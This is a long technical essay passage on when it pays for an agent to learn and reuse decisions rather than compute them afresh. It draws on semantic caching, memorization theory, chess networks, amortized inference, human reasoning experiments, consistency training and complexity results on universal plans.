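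Engineers who build caches for language models face this choice. An ordinary cache reuses a stored answer only when someone repeats a query exactly. A semantic cache also reuses it for queries with a similar meaning. It turns each query into a list of numbers, measures how close two lists are, and reuses the answer if the similarity is above a threshold. *Cortex* (2025) compares the two kinds on agents that look up information to answer multi-step questions. On the same questions, exact matching found a stored result less than 20% of the time, while matching by meaning found one more than 85% of the time.

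Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, show how much depends on the threshold. They tested several caches on public query collections, including chat prompts and web searches. The first three rows below are for an existing cache with a fixed threshold. The last row is for their own system, which learns from its errors when to reuse an answer and keeps wrong answers to at most 1% of all queries.

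| Rule for reusing an answer | Chat prompts | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.99 | 32% | 9% |
| Similarity above 0.98 | 52% | 17% |
| Similarity above 0.97 | 66% | 23% |
| At most 1% wrong answers | 26% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.02 more than doubles the share of queries that count as repeats, but many of the apparent repeats were different questions in similar words. At 0.97, more than 1% of the web searches received a wrong answer. Across all of Cui and colleagues' tests, the error rate at that threshold exceeded the permitted rate by as much as ten times.

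A type is the right size if one learned answer works for every decision in it. *MemBoost* (2026) describes two errors that a cache can make. A false hit returns the answer to a different question, and a false miss recomputes an answer that was already stored. Types that are too broad cause false hits, and types that are too narrow cause false misses.

The shop can test how broad its types should be. It takes pairs of past requests that a proposed grouping treats as the same type, makes both decisions from scratch, and checks how often the decision for one would have been wrong for the other. It then widens the types until the extra mistakes cost more than the extra reuse saves. If reusing an answer saves 5 cents and a mistake costs $1, widening is worthwhile as long as fewer than 5% of the additional reuses are wrong. The shop should count its one-off types only after it has settled how broad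 the types are.

How broadly to define a type of decision also depends on what the agent has learned. The hire in the dean's office can't rely on one stored yes or no for every "swap for a fee", because some of the swaps are worth $20 and others aren't. But a rule that ranks the three contracts and accepts only swaps that move up the ranking can cover them all. That rule also prevents the money pump, while storing a separate answer for each swap might not. A trained network may be able to handle even broader types, and the next section describes how to test this.

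A system that enforces an error limit can also reuse too little. In Cui and colleagues' tests, vCache, an earlier system, reused a stored answer only after checking it on at least four later queries. Between a third and two-thirds of its decisions concerned answers that it hadn't checked often enough. Choosing the best threshold for each stored answer with hindsight would have allowed at least four times as much reuse at the same error rate. So some decisions need fresh computation only because the agent can't yet tell that they are repeats.

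### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

Counting decisions gives a refund on a phone case the same weight as a refund on a wedding. If unusual requests tend to involve more money, 18% of the decisions could account for most of the possible losses.

The Good-Turing method can be adapted to weight decisions by what is at stake. The shop adds up what it would lose by getting each one-off decision wrong, then divides by the same sum for the whole log. Suppose the 1,800 one-off requests put $90,000 at risk and all 10,000 requests together put $120,000 at risk. New types then account for about 75% of what is at stake, although they are only 18% of the decisions.

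The weighted estimate is less reliable, because a few large losses can dominate it and the log may not include them. Suppose one type of mistake costs $1 million and the chance to make it comes up once in 100,000 decisions. That adds an average of $10 per decision to the $12 per decision at risk in the log. Yet a log of 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, so someone has to work out which large losses are possible without relying on the log.

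High stakes also change which types of decision are worth training for, because they make reliability more important. If the learned answer is the more reliable one, training for a type may be worthwhile after one or two uses instead of 100.

### What real streams look like

The best-known figure for novelty comes from Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller told a conference in New York that 15% of each day's searches are completely new. He was surprised that the figure stays at about 15% whenever Google recalculates it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: 15% Of All Queries Are Still Never Seen Before* reports that the share was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013.

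Over the same period, searches grew from 1.2 trillion a year in 2012 to 2015 to more than 5 trillion in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. If people drew their searches from a fixed power law with z = 1.1, a tenfold increase in the searches on record would lower the share of new searches from 15% to about 12%. A constant 15% suggests either an even longer tail or a steady supply of new things to search for. Mueller favours the second explanation.

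The figure probably overstates how many searches need a new answer, since two wordings of the same question presumably count as two searches. Google also returns results for searches it has never seen, so a new search doesn't necessarily need a new method.

With errors limited to 1%, Cui and colleagues' cache could reuse an answer for only 7% of web searches, leaving 93% to fresh computation. That share is far higher than Google's figure, but Google compares each search with all earlier searches, while the cache worked with a test set of 120,000. Returning a list of pages also tolerates more error than reusing one exact answer. And the amount of repetition in a test set depends partly on how researchers put it together.

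Reuse probably varies a lot between subjects. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) lists cache hit rates of 45% to 55% for programming queries and 6% to 12% for chat, legal, medical and financial ones. These figures need some caution because the paper's description of programming traffic seems inconsistent. It says that programming queries follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.2 and that the top 10% account for 45% of traffic, but with that exponent and 10,000 different queries, the top 10% would account for about 90%.

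The tasks people give AI models look much more repetitive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matched a million conversations from August 2025 to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up American occupations. It did the same with a million requests from businesses that use Claude through its programming interface, or API. The least common 80% of tasks made up only 12.7% of the conversations and 10.5% of the API requests.

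In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks in conversations from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations, and the most common, fixing errors in software, made up 6%. A second report (Anthropic, 2026) found that by February 2026 the share of the top ten had fallen to 19% in conversations but had risen from 32% to 33% in the API. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

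In Anthropic's August data, the relationship between rank and share among tasks with at least 0.1% of use implies a z of about 0.9 for both conversations and API requests. The formula above doesn't work for z below 1, because the probabilities of an endless list of types would add up to infinity. But O*NET is a finite list. With enough decisions, even a task that makes up one in a million requests will come up 100 times, so the share that needs fresh computation eventually falls to zero.

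The O*NET figures show that people keep asking for the same kinds of work, but the decisions Claude faces within each kind may still be mostly new. "Fixing errors in software", for example, covers an enormous number of different bugs, and no stored answer could fix them all. The repetition is useful if a model can learn a general skill for each kind of work, but it doesn't show that the model can reuse its answers.

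These figures also depend on how finely tasks are divided. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into smaller requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, so coding grew as a share of API traffic without making the traffic much more concentrated. Coarser categories make the use of Claude look even more repetitive. When Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, just over 30 categories, such as explanations and reports, covered 93% of the conversations, and the top three covered 43%.

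### Why rare cases can be worth remembering

The power-law sum leaves out every type expected to occur fewer than 100 times. That makes sense if each type needs its own resource-intensive training, but less so if the agent worked out the decision the first time and only has to remember the answer.

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a reason to remember even decisions that have come up only once. He wanted to explain why the most accurate image and text classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. He defines an example as memorized if the model gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

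Feldman divides the data into subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. In a set of n examples with a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some are so rare that they will probably never appear again. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, so they have a reasonable chance of reappearing. One example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart. A model that doesn't memorize one-off examples therefore also loses the useful ones, whose subpopulations together account for a substantial share of future cases.

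He works out the loss for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. On average, each of those subpopulations would appear about 0.47 times in the next 50,000 cases. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit these one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15%.

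On the same figures, a decision type that an agent has met once in 50,000 decisions would come up about nine more times in the next million. Training for it separately wouldn't be worthwhile if k is 100, but keeping the answer would be if storing and finding it takes less computation than working it out nine times. Nine is an average, and many stored answers would never be used. The agent also has to search a growing library, which was PRODIGY's problem.

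Feldman's argument that a model needs to memorize applies only where the model can't work out the right label from its other examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later theoretical work also found memorizing one-off examples necessary for high accuracy on long-tailed data, but says it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets. It also says that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Similarly, an agent that stores a mistaken decision would repeat the mistake.

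Another review, *SoK* (2023), distinguishes examples that a model memorizes from examples that help it. Models probably memorize everything in the tail, but only some of those examples improve the prediction for even one test case. The degree of memorization isn't enough to identify the helpful ones, because models memorize useless and mislabelled examples just as strongly.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorizing rare examples can help with new combinations of them. The shop's agent might have handled one request about an unusual product and another with an unusual reason. If it can combine what it remembers from both, it may be able to decide a request with that same product and reason, even though the Good-Turing estimate would count the request as new.

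## Testing whether learned coherence carries over to unseen decisions

A new decision can have a familiar structure. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. The main reply to the objection from new decisions is therefore that training is worthwhile if the structure recurs, even if no single decision does. But this only helps an agent that learned the structure in training, and a high score on familiar decisions doesn't show that it did.

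### How transfer adds uses

Transfer is the success of what an agent learned on some types of decision when it applies that learning to types it never trained on. In the break-even sum, transfer adds uses. Suppose a trained type comes up n times, and each untrained type j comes up nⱼ times. Then

effective uses = n + Σ (tⱼ × nⱼ)

where tⱼ is the net saving on type j as a fraction of S, the saving on the trained type. If the learned answers work equally well on both types, tⱼ is 1. If they save nothing compared with computing afresh, tⱼ is 0. Training for a type pays once its effective uses reach the break-even number.

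Suppose a refund type comes up only five times in a million decisions and has a break-even number of 100. It isn't worth training on by itself. But if it resembles 200 untrained types that are equally rare, and t is 0.1 for each, its effective uses are 5 + 200 × 5 × 0.1 = 105, so training on it is worthwhile. If several trained types help with the same untrained one, the count for each should include only the help it adds.

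Transfer can also be negative. Suppose S is 50 cents, and on an unfamiliar type of decision the learned answers cause an extra $1 mistake 20% of the time. The saving falls to 30 cents, so t is 0.6. If they cause the extra mistake 60% of the time, the agent loses 10 cents per use, and t is −0.2. The agent should then compute its answers from scratch, if it can tell that the type is unfamiliar.

### Chess without search

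Chess is a good test of transfer because nearly every game soon reaches positions that no stored table would contain. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without searching through continuations. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess. For every position, they had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This gave them 15.3 billion examples from about 530 million positions. Their largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

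About 85% of the positions in the test games and almost 99% of the starting positions in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles did not appear in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, finding every move of the solution in each. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

It did less well against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs, with these results:

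| Program | Searches? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from. By the usual formula for chess ratings, it would score about 9% against that opponent. AlphaZero and Leela learned by playing against themselves, and search raised their ratings by more than 400 points each. So even Leela's network, the strongest here without search, played much better with fresh computation.

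Later networks narrowed the gap. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team aimed for playing strength instead of copying a search engine. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the Leela team's networks of similar size play better with less computation because their design is adapted to chess. In one test position, the Leela team's network traps a white rook if a white pawn is on a particular square, but doesn't try to if the pawn is missing. A player who only remembered roughly similar positions could easily miss the difference.

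The chess results are evidence of transfer, but they don't show that the network saved computing time overall. Labelling the positions took about 8,864 days of computing time, and Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to judge all the legal moves in a position. Even if training and running the network took no computing time, it would have to make about 510 million decisions to make up for the labelling, or play nearly 13 million games at 40 moves each. The researchers also couldn't have saved much by using far less data, because with only 10,000 games the larger networks began to fit the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new positions, and accuracy kept improving as the researchers added more games.

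The games also revealed a lack of coherence that scores on single positions don't show. When several moves all win, the network may give them the same top estimate, and it has no record of which plan it was following. It can start on one forced win, switch to another at the next move, and eventually draw or even lose, although each move is fine by itself. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues relied on Stockfish's search for coherence in some winning positions. If the network rated its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that they were winning, the program played Stockfish's choice.

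### When one function can replace separate solutions

A second problem in the games comes from the network's input, which includes little more than the current position. Players can draw if the same position occurs three times, so the same board may need different moves depending on the history. The network has to treat these cases alike, and more training can't correct this because the input lacks the history.

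The amortization gap is the loss in quality from using one learned function for all cases instead of solving each case separately. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) worked out when a learned function can close this gap. They consider datasets in which each observation has a hidden cause. One method fits a separate estimate of the cause for every observation, while the amortized method learns a single function from observations to estimates. The separate method could produce any set of estimates that the function produces, so the function can at best match it.

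The gap closes only if identical observations have identical best answers. Margossian and Blei prove that, in general, this holds only for "simple hierarchical models". In these models, each observation depends on its own hidden cause and on factors common to the whole dataset, and the hidden causes don't influence one another. The learned function must also be flexible enough to represent the best answers.

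Suppose an exam score depends on the difficulty of the exam, the student's ability and luck. If ability and luck vary equally, the best estimate of how many points a student's ability added is half the difference between the score and the average. With an average of 70, the rule is to halve the score and subtract 35, and it works for any number of students. Margossian and Blei tested a model like this on 10,000 simulated observations. A straight-line function matched the estimates fitted separately for each observation, in about a tenth as many training steps. On 10,000 pictures of clothing, a modest network also matched separate fitting and was two to three times faster.

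Some models need a function with more inputs. If a hidden cause depends on the previous observation, the function can close the gap by taking both observations as input. But in a hidden Markov model, each hidden state influences the next, so every observation affects the estimate of every state to a different degree. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models, no function that takes only part of the data as input can close the gap, however flexible it is.

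The same difficulty arises when decisions depend on one another. If the best answer to one choice depends on thirty others, a function given only that choice can't always match an agent that solves them together. A fixed ranking of the dean's contracts avoids this problem because the same ranking applies to every offer.

Closing the amortization gap doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. Margossian and Blei's separate method is itself an approximation that treats the hidden causes as independent, so a function with no gap can still reproduce that method's errors.

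They also suggest an informal check, in which designers start from the learned answers, run a few steps of the separate method, and see whether the answers improve. If they do, the function may not be flexible enough, or training may have settled on a poor solution. The same check could work for an agent's decisions if designers let the agent compute a little longer and record how often its answer improves. *Hybrid predictive coding*, a theory of perception, makes a similar process part of normal operation. A learned first guess starts a slower, step-by-step inference, and the result trains later guesses. In a stable environment, the guesses become so accurate that little of the step-by-step inference is needed.

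### Inputs unlike the training data

A function can close the amortization gap on its training data and still do badly on new data. Margossian and Blei leave accuracy on held-out data as an open question, but the exam example shows one way a function can fail. A new student who takes the same exam gets a good estimate. If the next exam is harder and the average falls to 60, the old rule underrates every student by 5 points, so an average student gets −5 instead of 0.

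The rule still ranks students sensibly within the group that took the second exam, so looking for contradictions within that group would reveal none. The errors matter when someone uses the estimates to choose between students who took different exams. A check for coherence therefore has to compare new types of decision with old ones.

Cond-FiP, the causal network, had a similar weakness with unfamiliar kinds of noise.

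### How people reuse their inferences

Human experiments show that reusing an inference is beneficial but can cause incoherence. Dasgupta and colleagues asked 84 people to imagine that a friend is looking at a photo and mentions one object in it, such as a table. The participants estimated the probability that the photo also contains an object beginning with C. Some versions included likely examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain), some included unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe), and some included none. All three versions ask for the same probability. The participants then estimated the probability of an object beginning with C or R, without examples.

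Dasgupta's thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, gives the average answers across six pairs of questions like this:

| Examples in the first question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 59% | 58% |
| None | 50% | 57% |
| Unlikely | 31% | 46% |

Unlikely examples in the first question lowered the answer to the second by about 10 percentage points. Likely examples did not significantly change the average answer to the second, although a more detailed analysis found a small effect. The first row also suggests a contradiction, because the average answer fell slightly even though an object beginning with C or R must be at least as likely as one beginning with C.

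Dasgupta and colleagues ran a second experiment with 80 people to test whether participants had simply stayed close to the first number they gave. Half of the second questions had no letter in common with the first (C, then T or R). The two answers correlated at 0.41 when the questions overlapped and at 0.15 when they didn't, so participants seem to have reused the content of the first answer.

Participants also had to remember digits during one of the two questions. Those who did this during the second question remembered the digits better if the questions overlapped, which suggests that reuse reduced the effort of answering. Remembering digits during the first question made the carry-over stronger. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that people mostly keep a summary, such as a single probability, instead of every object they thought of. With less attention for the first question, people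 think of fewer objects and give a more biased answer, and the summary preserves that bias.

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the object in the photo changed between questions. A chair might become a book, which tends to appear with similar things, or a road, which doesn't. Among 100 participants, likely examples had a significant lasting effect when the two objects were similar but not when they were different. However, the difference between the two conditions fell just short of significance, and unlikely examples had no detectable lasting effect in either. The evidence that people judge how similar two situations are before reusing an answer is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reuse answers at all.

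People may also learn a general way of answering from the questions they usually meet. *A theory of learning to infer*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, starts from two apparently opposite errors. In some studies people give too little weight to how likely something was beforehand, and in others to new evidence. According to Dasgupta's thesis, the theory is that the brain learns a function from questions to probabilities. The function has limited capacity, so it becomes most accurate for common questions and learns to neglect information that has rarely made a difference. In an experiment, changing the mix of questions changed which of the two errors people made.

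A doctor could develop this kind of bias. Suppose half of her patients have the disease she tests for, and the test is right 99% of the time. A positive result then means a 99% chance of disease, so she can safely rely on the test alone. If she moves to screening healthy people, of whom one in 1,000 has the disease, a positive result means only about a 9% chance. Her learned answer would still be 99%, which contradicts what she knows about how rare the disease is.

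### A proof about new mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a learner that provably becomes coherent about statements it has not encountered. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a separate process slowly supplies proofs. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The learner must set these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

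Suppose statement n says that a particular program outputs 0 when given the number n. The statement is quick to write down, but running the program might take longer than the age of the universe. If all the statements are provable, the learner's probability for statement n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof arrives much later. Otherwise the price of a share in statement n on day n would keep dropping below some level, such as 95 cents, and a trader who noticed the pattern could keep buying shares that eventually pay a dollar.

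The learner also picks up relations between statements. If it receives three new statements each day, and exactly one of them is provably true, the probabilities it gives them eventually add up to nearly 1, even before it can tell which one is true. This is a form of coherence, and it extends to new statements because they follow a pattern. When no efficient method can predict which statements are true, the learner's probabilities settle near the fraction that are true overall. For example, it would give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, provided the digits are unpredictable in this sense.

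The proof requires an efficient program that generates the statements, and nobody has such a program for refund requests or job offers. The guarantee also applies only in the long run and sets no limit on how many early statements the learner gets wrong, so an agent could be retired before the guarantee became useful. Finally, the learner never stops computing, and the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is far too slow for practical use. The theorem shows that a learner can be coherent about new statements, but not whether a single round of training can achieve this with a practical amount of computation.

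### Training language models to be consistent

Language models often give different answers to prompts that differ only in framing, style or surrounding context. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this a key problem in making models behave as intended. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one, so the trainers don't need to know the right answer.

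Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether learned coherence carries over to new kinds of prompt alteration. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts with one kind of bias, in which the user suggests an answer. The training reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same bias, and by an average of 37% with kinds of bias left out of the training. If all biased answers are equally harmful, t is about 0.43 for the untrained kinds (37 ÷ 86). Testing only on new tasks with the same bias would have overstated the benefit for new kinds of bias by more than a factor of two.

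Later methods differ in what they train the model to keep the same. Irpan and colleagues (2025) matched activity inside the network instead of the words it produces. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* adds two ways of doing this, matching the activity of hidden units and matching attention, which controls how much the model draws on each part of the prompt. It also applies consistency training to new situations, including some with an adversary, such as a user who tries to wear the model down over several turns.

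Even without special training, a model's consistency depends on what changes in the prompt. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested several models on varied versions of the same problems. When only the order of the worked examples changed, every model scored above 0.9 for consistency. Scores were lower when the wording of the problem changed and lowest when the language did, differences that a single consistency score would hide.

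Test design can also make transfer look better than it is. According to the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), one standard approach is to use rules or templates to generate variations of the prompts in an existing benchmark. If the same templates produce both the training and test prompts, the test prompts will be new but will vary only in ways the model saw during training.

Consistency is also a weaker property than coherence. A model that answers yes to everything is perfectly consistent. The hire in the dean's office could respond identically to every wording of each offer and still pay $60 to end up with the original contract. Tests therefore need to compare answers to different questions as well as to different versions of the same question.

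### A test for a particular agent

The test should hold out whole types of decision from training. If the shop with the refund agent picks test requests at random from its log, many will closely resemble requests in the training data. It could instead hold out every request about certain products, every request with certain reasons, and some combinations of products and reasons that appear separately in the training data. The number of types matters more than the number of requests. Testing 3,000 requests of three types gives a precise result for those types but little evidence about a fourth. If the model can reason before answering, the testers have to switch the reasoning off, or they will be measuring computation the model does when it answers.

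Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent's choices are coherent. Suppose an agent compares every pair of 20 options and gets 95% of the comparisons right. If its errors are independent, about 54 of the 1,140 possible sets of three options will form a cycle like the hire's. But an agent that ranks one option nine or ten places too low and makes no other mistakes will also get about 95% right, and it will have no cycles.

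To find contradictions, the testers need sets of linked questions. A set might contain the same request in different words, an event and a broader event that includes it, or three options compared in all three pairs. Some sets should link types of decision held out of training with types used in it, since the exam rule looked fine until someone compared students from different exams. If 300 independent sets contain no contradictions, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. They should also estimate the losses that any contradictions would cause, because some may never cause one.

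The testers can then plot accuracy and contradictions against distance from the training data. They need to choose a measure of distance before they see the results, or they could pick one that makes the agent look better. For the shop, a simple measure is how many features of a request, such as its product or reason, never appeared in training. The third experiment on human reuse used a more exact measure, the difference in how likely other objects were to appear in the photos with each of the two objects.

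The shop should run the same test on fresh computation, so that it can compare the two methods' costs and losses at each distance. The saving from the learned answers may fall to zero at some distance, and beyond that the agent should compute afresh. The shop can then check its log for how many new requests fall within that limit. If two-thirds of the 18% do, only 6% of all requests need fresh computation because they are new.

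## Checking whether the answers can be stored at all

Even if training required no resources, so that F was zero, the learned answers would have to fit into a table or network of practical size, and the agent would have to retrieve them quickly. For some kinds of decision this is probably impossible, however long the training lasts. Where it is possible, training with F at zero would be worthwhile whenever a learned answer saved anything.

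### The dispute over universal plans

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings should use universal plans, which fix an action for every situation in advance. The robot then only has to read its sensors and look up what to do. His example was a world of toy blocks in which a baby wanders around knocking them over. An ordinary plan fails when the baby moves a block, but a universal plan already has an action for the new arrangement.

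Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that such a plan would usually be too large to store, even if working it out took no effort. Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, which makes 2ⁿ situations. If the robot only has to decide whether to act, a plan is a list of 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such lists.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could carry out a plan. He built them from gates, each of which takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns one output. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any of the n sensors or any other gate, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits with g gates. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so if there are more plans than circuits, some plans have no circuit of that size.

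With 20 sensors, there are 1,048,576 situations and 2^1,048,576 plans. There are as many possible circuits as plans only at about 31,000 gates. With 10,000 gates, fewer than one plan in 2^742,000 would have a circuit. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the gates needed, so 30 sensors require about 20 million and 40 require about 15 billion. Giving the robot fewer actions to choose from hardly helps, since these figures are already for a single yes-or-no decision.

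The same counting applies to trained networks. At 16 bits each, the 270 million parameters of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network take up about 4.3 billion bits, just enough to give every yes-or-no plan for 32 sensors its own setting of the parameters. With 33 sensors, the network could not represent most plans, however it was trained.

### Why real problems may need much less

"Most plans" here means most of the lists that could come from tossing a coin for every situation. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that the argument applies to any task with many inputs, and would also show that vision is impossible because an image has so many pixels. Real tasks have regularities, and a system that uses them can be exponentially smaller. The chess network must rely on regularities too, because a chess position takes far more than 32 yes-or-no facts to describe.

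Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 362,880 arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that can copy any stack of blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates made its decisions.

Blockhead moves a few markers around a picture of the blocks. To uncover a block, it moves a marker to the top of the heap, puts whatever is there on the table, and repeats this until the block is clear. It doesn't have to identify the blocks it removes, so it can treat a vast number of arrangements alike.

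The program also includes a visual system, separate from the 152 gates, that finds the blocks and moves the markers. Chapman gave it direct access to the simulated blocks instead of making it interpret pictures. Ginsberg had already complained about a similar solution by Nils Nilsson, who added sensors that detected how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Chapman's visual operations are more general than Nilsson's sensors. But Blockhead is compact partly because it does some of the work at the moment of decision, taking many small steps for each block it moves and keeping track of its markers between steps.

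Schoppers (1994) quantified the argument from structure in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. Many combinations of sensor readings can't occur in a real world, so he counted the possible states of the world, w, instead of the sensors, which Ginsberg had assumed vary independently. An average plan still grows roughly in proportion to w/log w, which is far too fast, since N blocks have about N^N states. But his actual universal plans for blocks grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729.

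The difference comes from rules with variables. A single rule, "If something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table", works for every block. Schoppers's general formula raises w/log w to the power 1/log_p(p + (b − 1)v), where each action has p preconditions, v of which introduce a new variable with b possible values. With three preconditions, one new variable and ten values, the exponent is about 0.44. A plan that would otherwise need a trillion entries needs about 200,000, ignoring constant factors.

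Schoppers and Ginsberg were closer than their dispute suggests. In his 1989 reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers described universal plans as a way to save time by using more memory, and said he found both extremes undesirable. Ginsberg had no objection to planning ahead for all reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, he distinguished plans that cover every situation from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His counting argument is against complete coverage. When something unlikely happens, an agent with partial coverage has to either plan again, perhaps because its stored action is "plan now", or accept the limits of what its designers foresaw.

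### A theorem about small, fast plans

The counting argument shows that some plans need enormous circuits, but doesn't identify one that anybody would want. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), found a family of simple planning problems for which no universal plan can be both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture is false. A plan is small and fast if its size and the time it takes to choose an action grow at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description. The plan otherwise only has to avoid impossible actions and eventually reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable.

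Their proof uses 3SAT. A 3SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. 3SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3SAT, the proof is a list of values that satisfies every clause. 3SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

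Jonsson and Bäckström turn 3SAT into a planning problem. The agent sets each variable to true or false, can't change it afterwards, and ticks off clauses that its choices satisfy. Its goal is to tick every clause on a checklist of all possible clauses over n variables, of which there are at most 8n³. In the starting position for a particular formula, every clause that isn't in the formula is already ticked, so the agent can complete the checklist only if some choice of values satisfies the formula. The formula affects only the starting position. The actions and the goal are the same for every formula with n variables, so one universal plan has to handle all of them.

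Suppose a small, fast universal plan existed for every n. To solve a formula, one could set up its starting position and run the plan repeatedly to get each next action, until it returned success or failure. The agent can set each variable and tick each clause only once, so this takes at most 8n³ + 2n actions, or 8,020 for ten variables. Since the plan computes each action in polynomial time, the whole procedure also runs in polynomial time.

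It doesn't matter how anyone found the plan. Complexity theorists model such help as advice, an extra string that a program receives with its input and that depends only on the input's length. Finding the advice may take any amount of work, and the advice may even be uncomputable. This makes it a good model of training with unlimited computation, with the trained network's parameters as the string. The class P/poly contains the problems that programs can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. A small, fast universal plan for every n would put 3SAT, and therefore all of NP, in P/poly.

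In 1982, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "is there" and "for every". An NP question asks only whether something exists, such as a choice of values that satisfies a formula. A question one level higher might ask whether there is a move that works against every reply, and further levels add more moves and replies. After the collapse, two alternating parts could express all of these questions.

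The collapse happens because advice lets the two kinds of question change places. If good advice for finding y exists, then instead of asking whether every x has a matching y, we can ask whether some advice string leads to a matching y for every x. Repeating this swap shortens any longer alternation between the two kinds of question. Complexity theorists widely believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, although nobody has proved it.

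Universal plans are easy to construct if they only have to be small or fast, not both. Jonsson and Bäckström's fast version stores the best action for every state in a huge decision tree, which the agent follows by checking one feature of the state at a time. Their small version is an ordinary planner that finds the shortest solution from the current state, takes its first step and then plans again. It needs modest memory but may take exponential time.

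This planner looks for the shortest solution, which matters when an agent replans after each step. Suppose an agent wants to lock a door, and its planner accepts any solution that works. Whether the light is on or off, the planner proposes flicking the switch and then locking the door. The plan would work if the agent completed it, but an agent that takes only the first step before replanning will flick the switch forever. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had a similar problem when it drifted between different forced wins.

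Bart Selman had proved a related result in 1994: unless NP is in P/poly, some goal in the blocks world has no small, fast universal plan that always gives the shortest solution. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) had already shown that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. If extra moves are acceptable, a robot can avoid this difficulty by putting every block on the table and building from there. Allowing extra moves doesn't help with Jonsson and Bäckström's problems, where finding any solution is hard.

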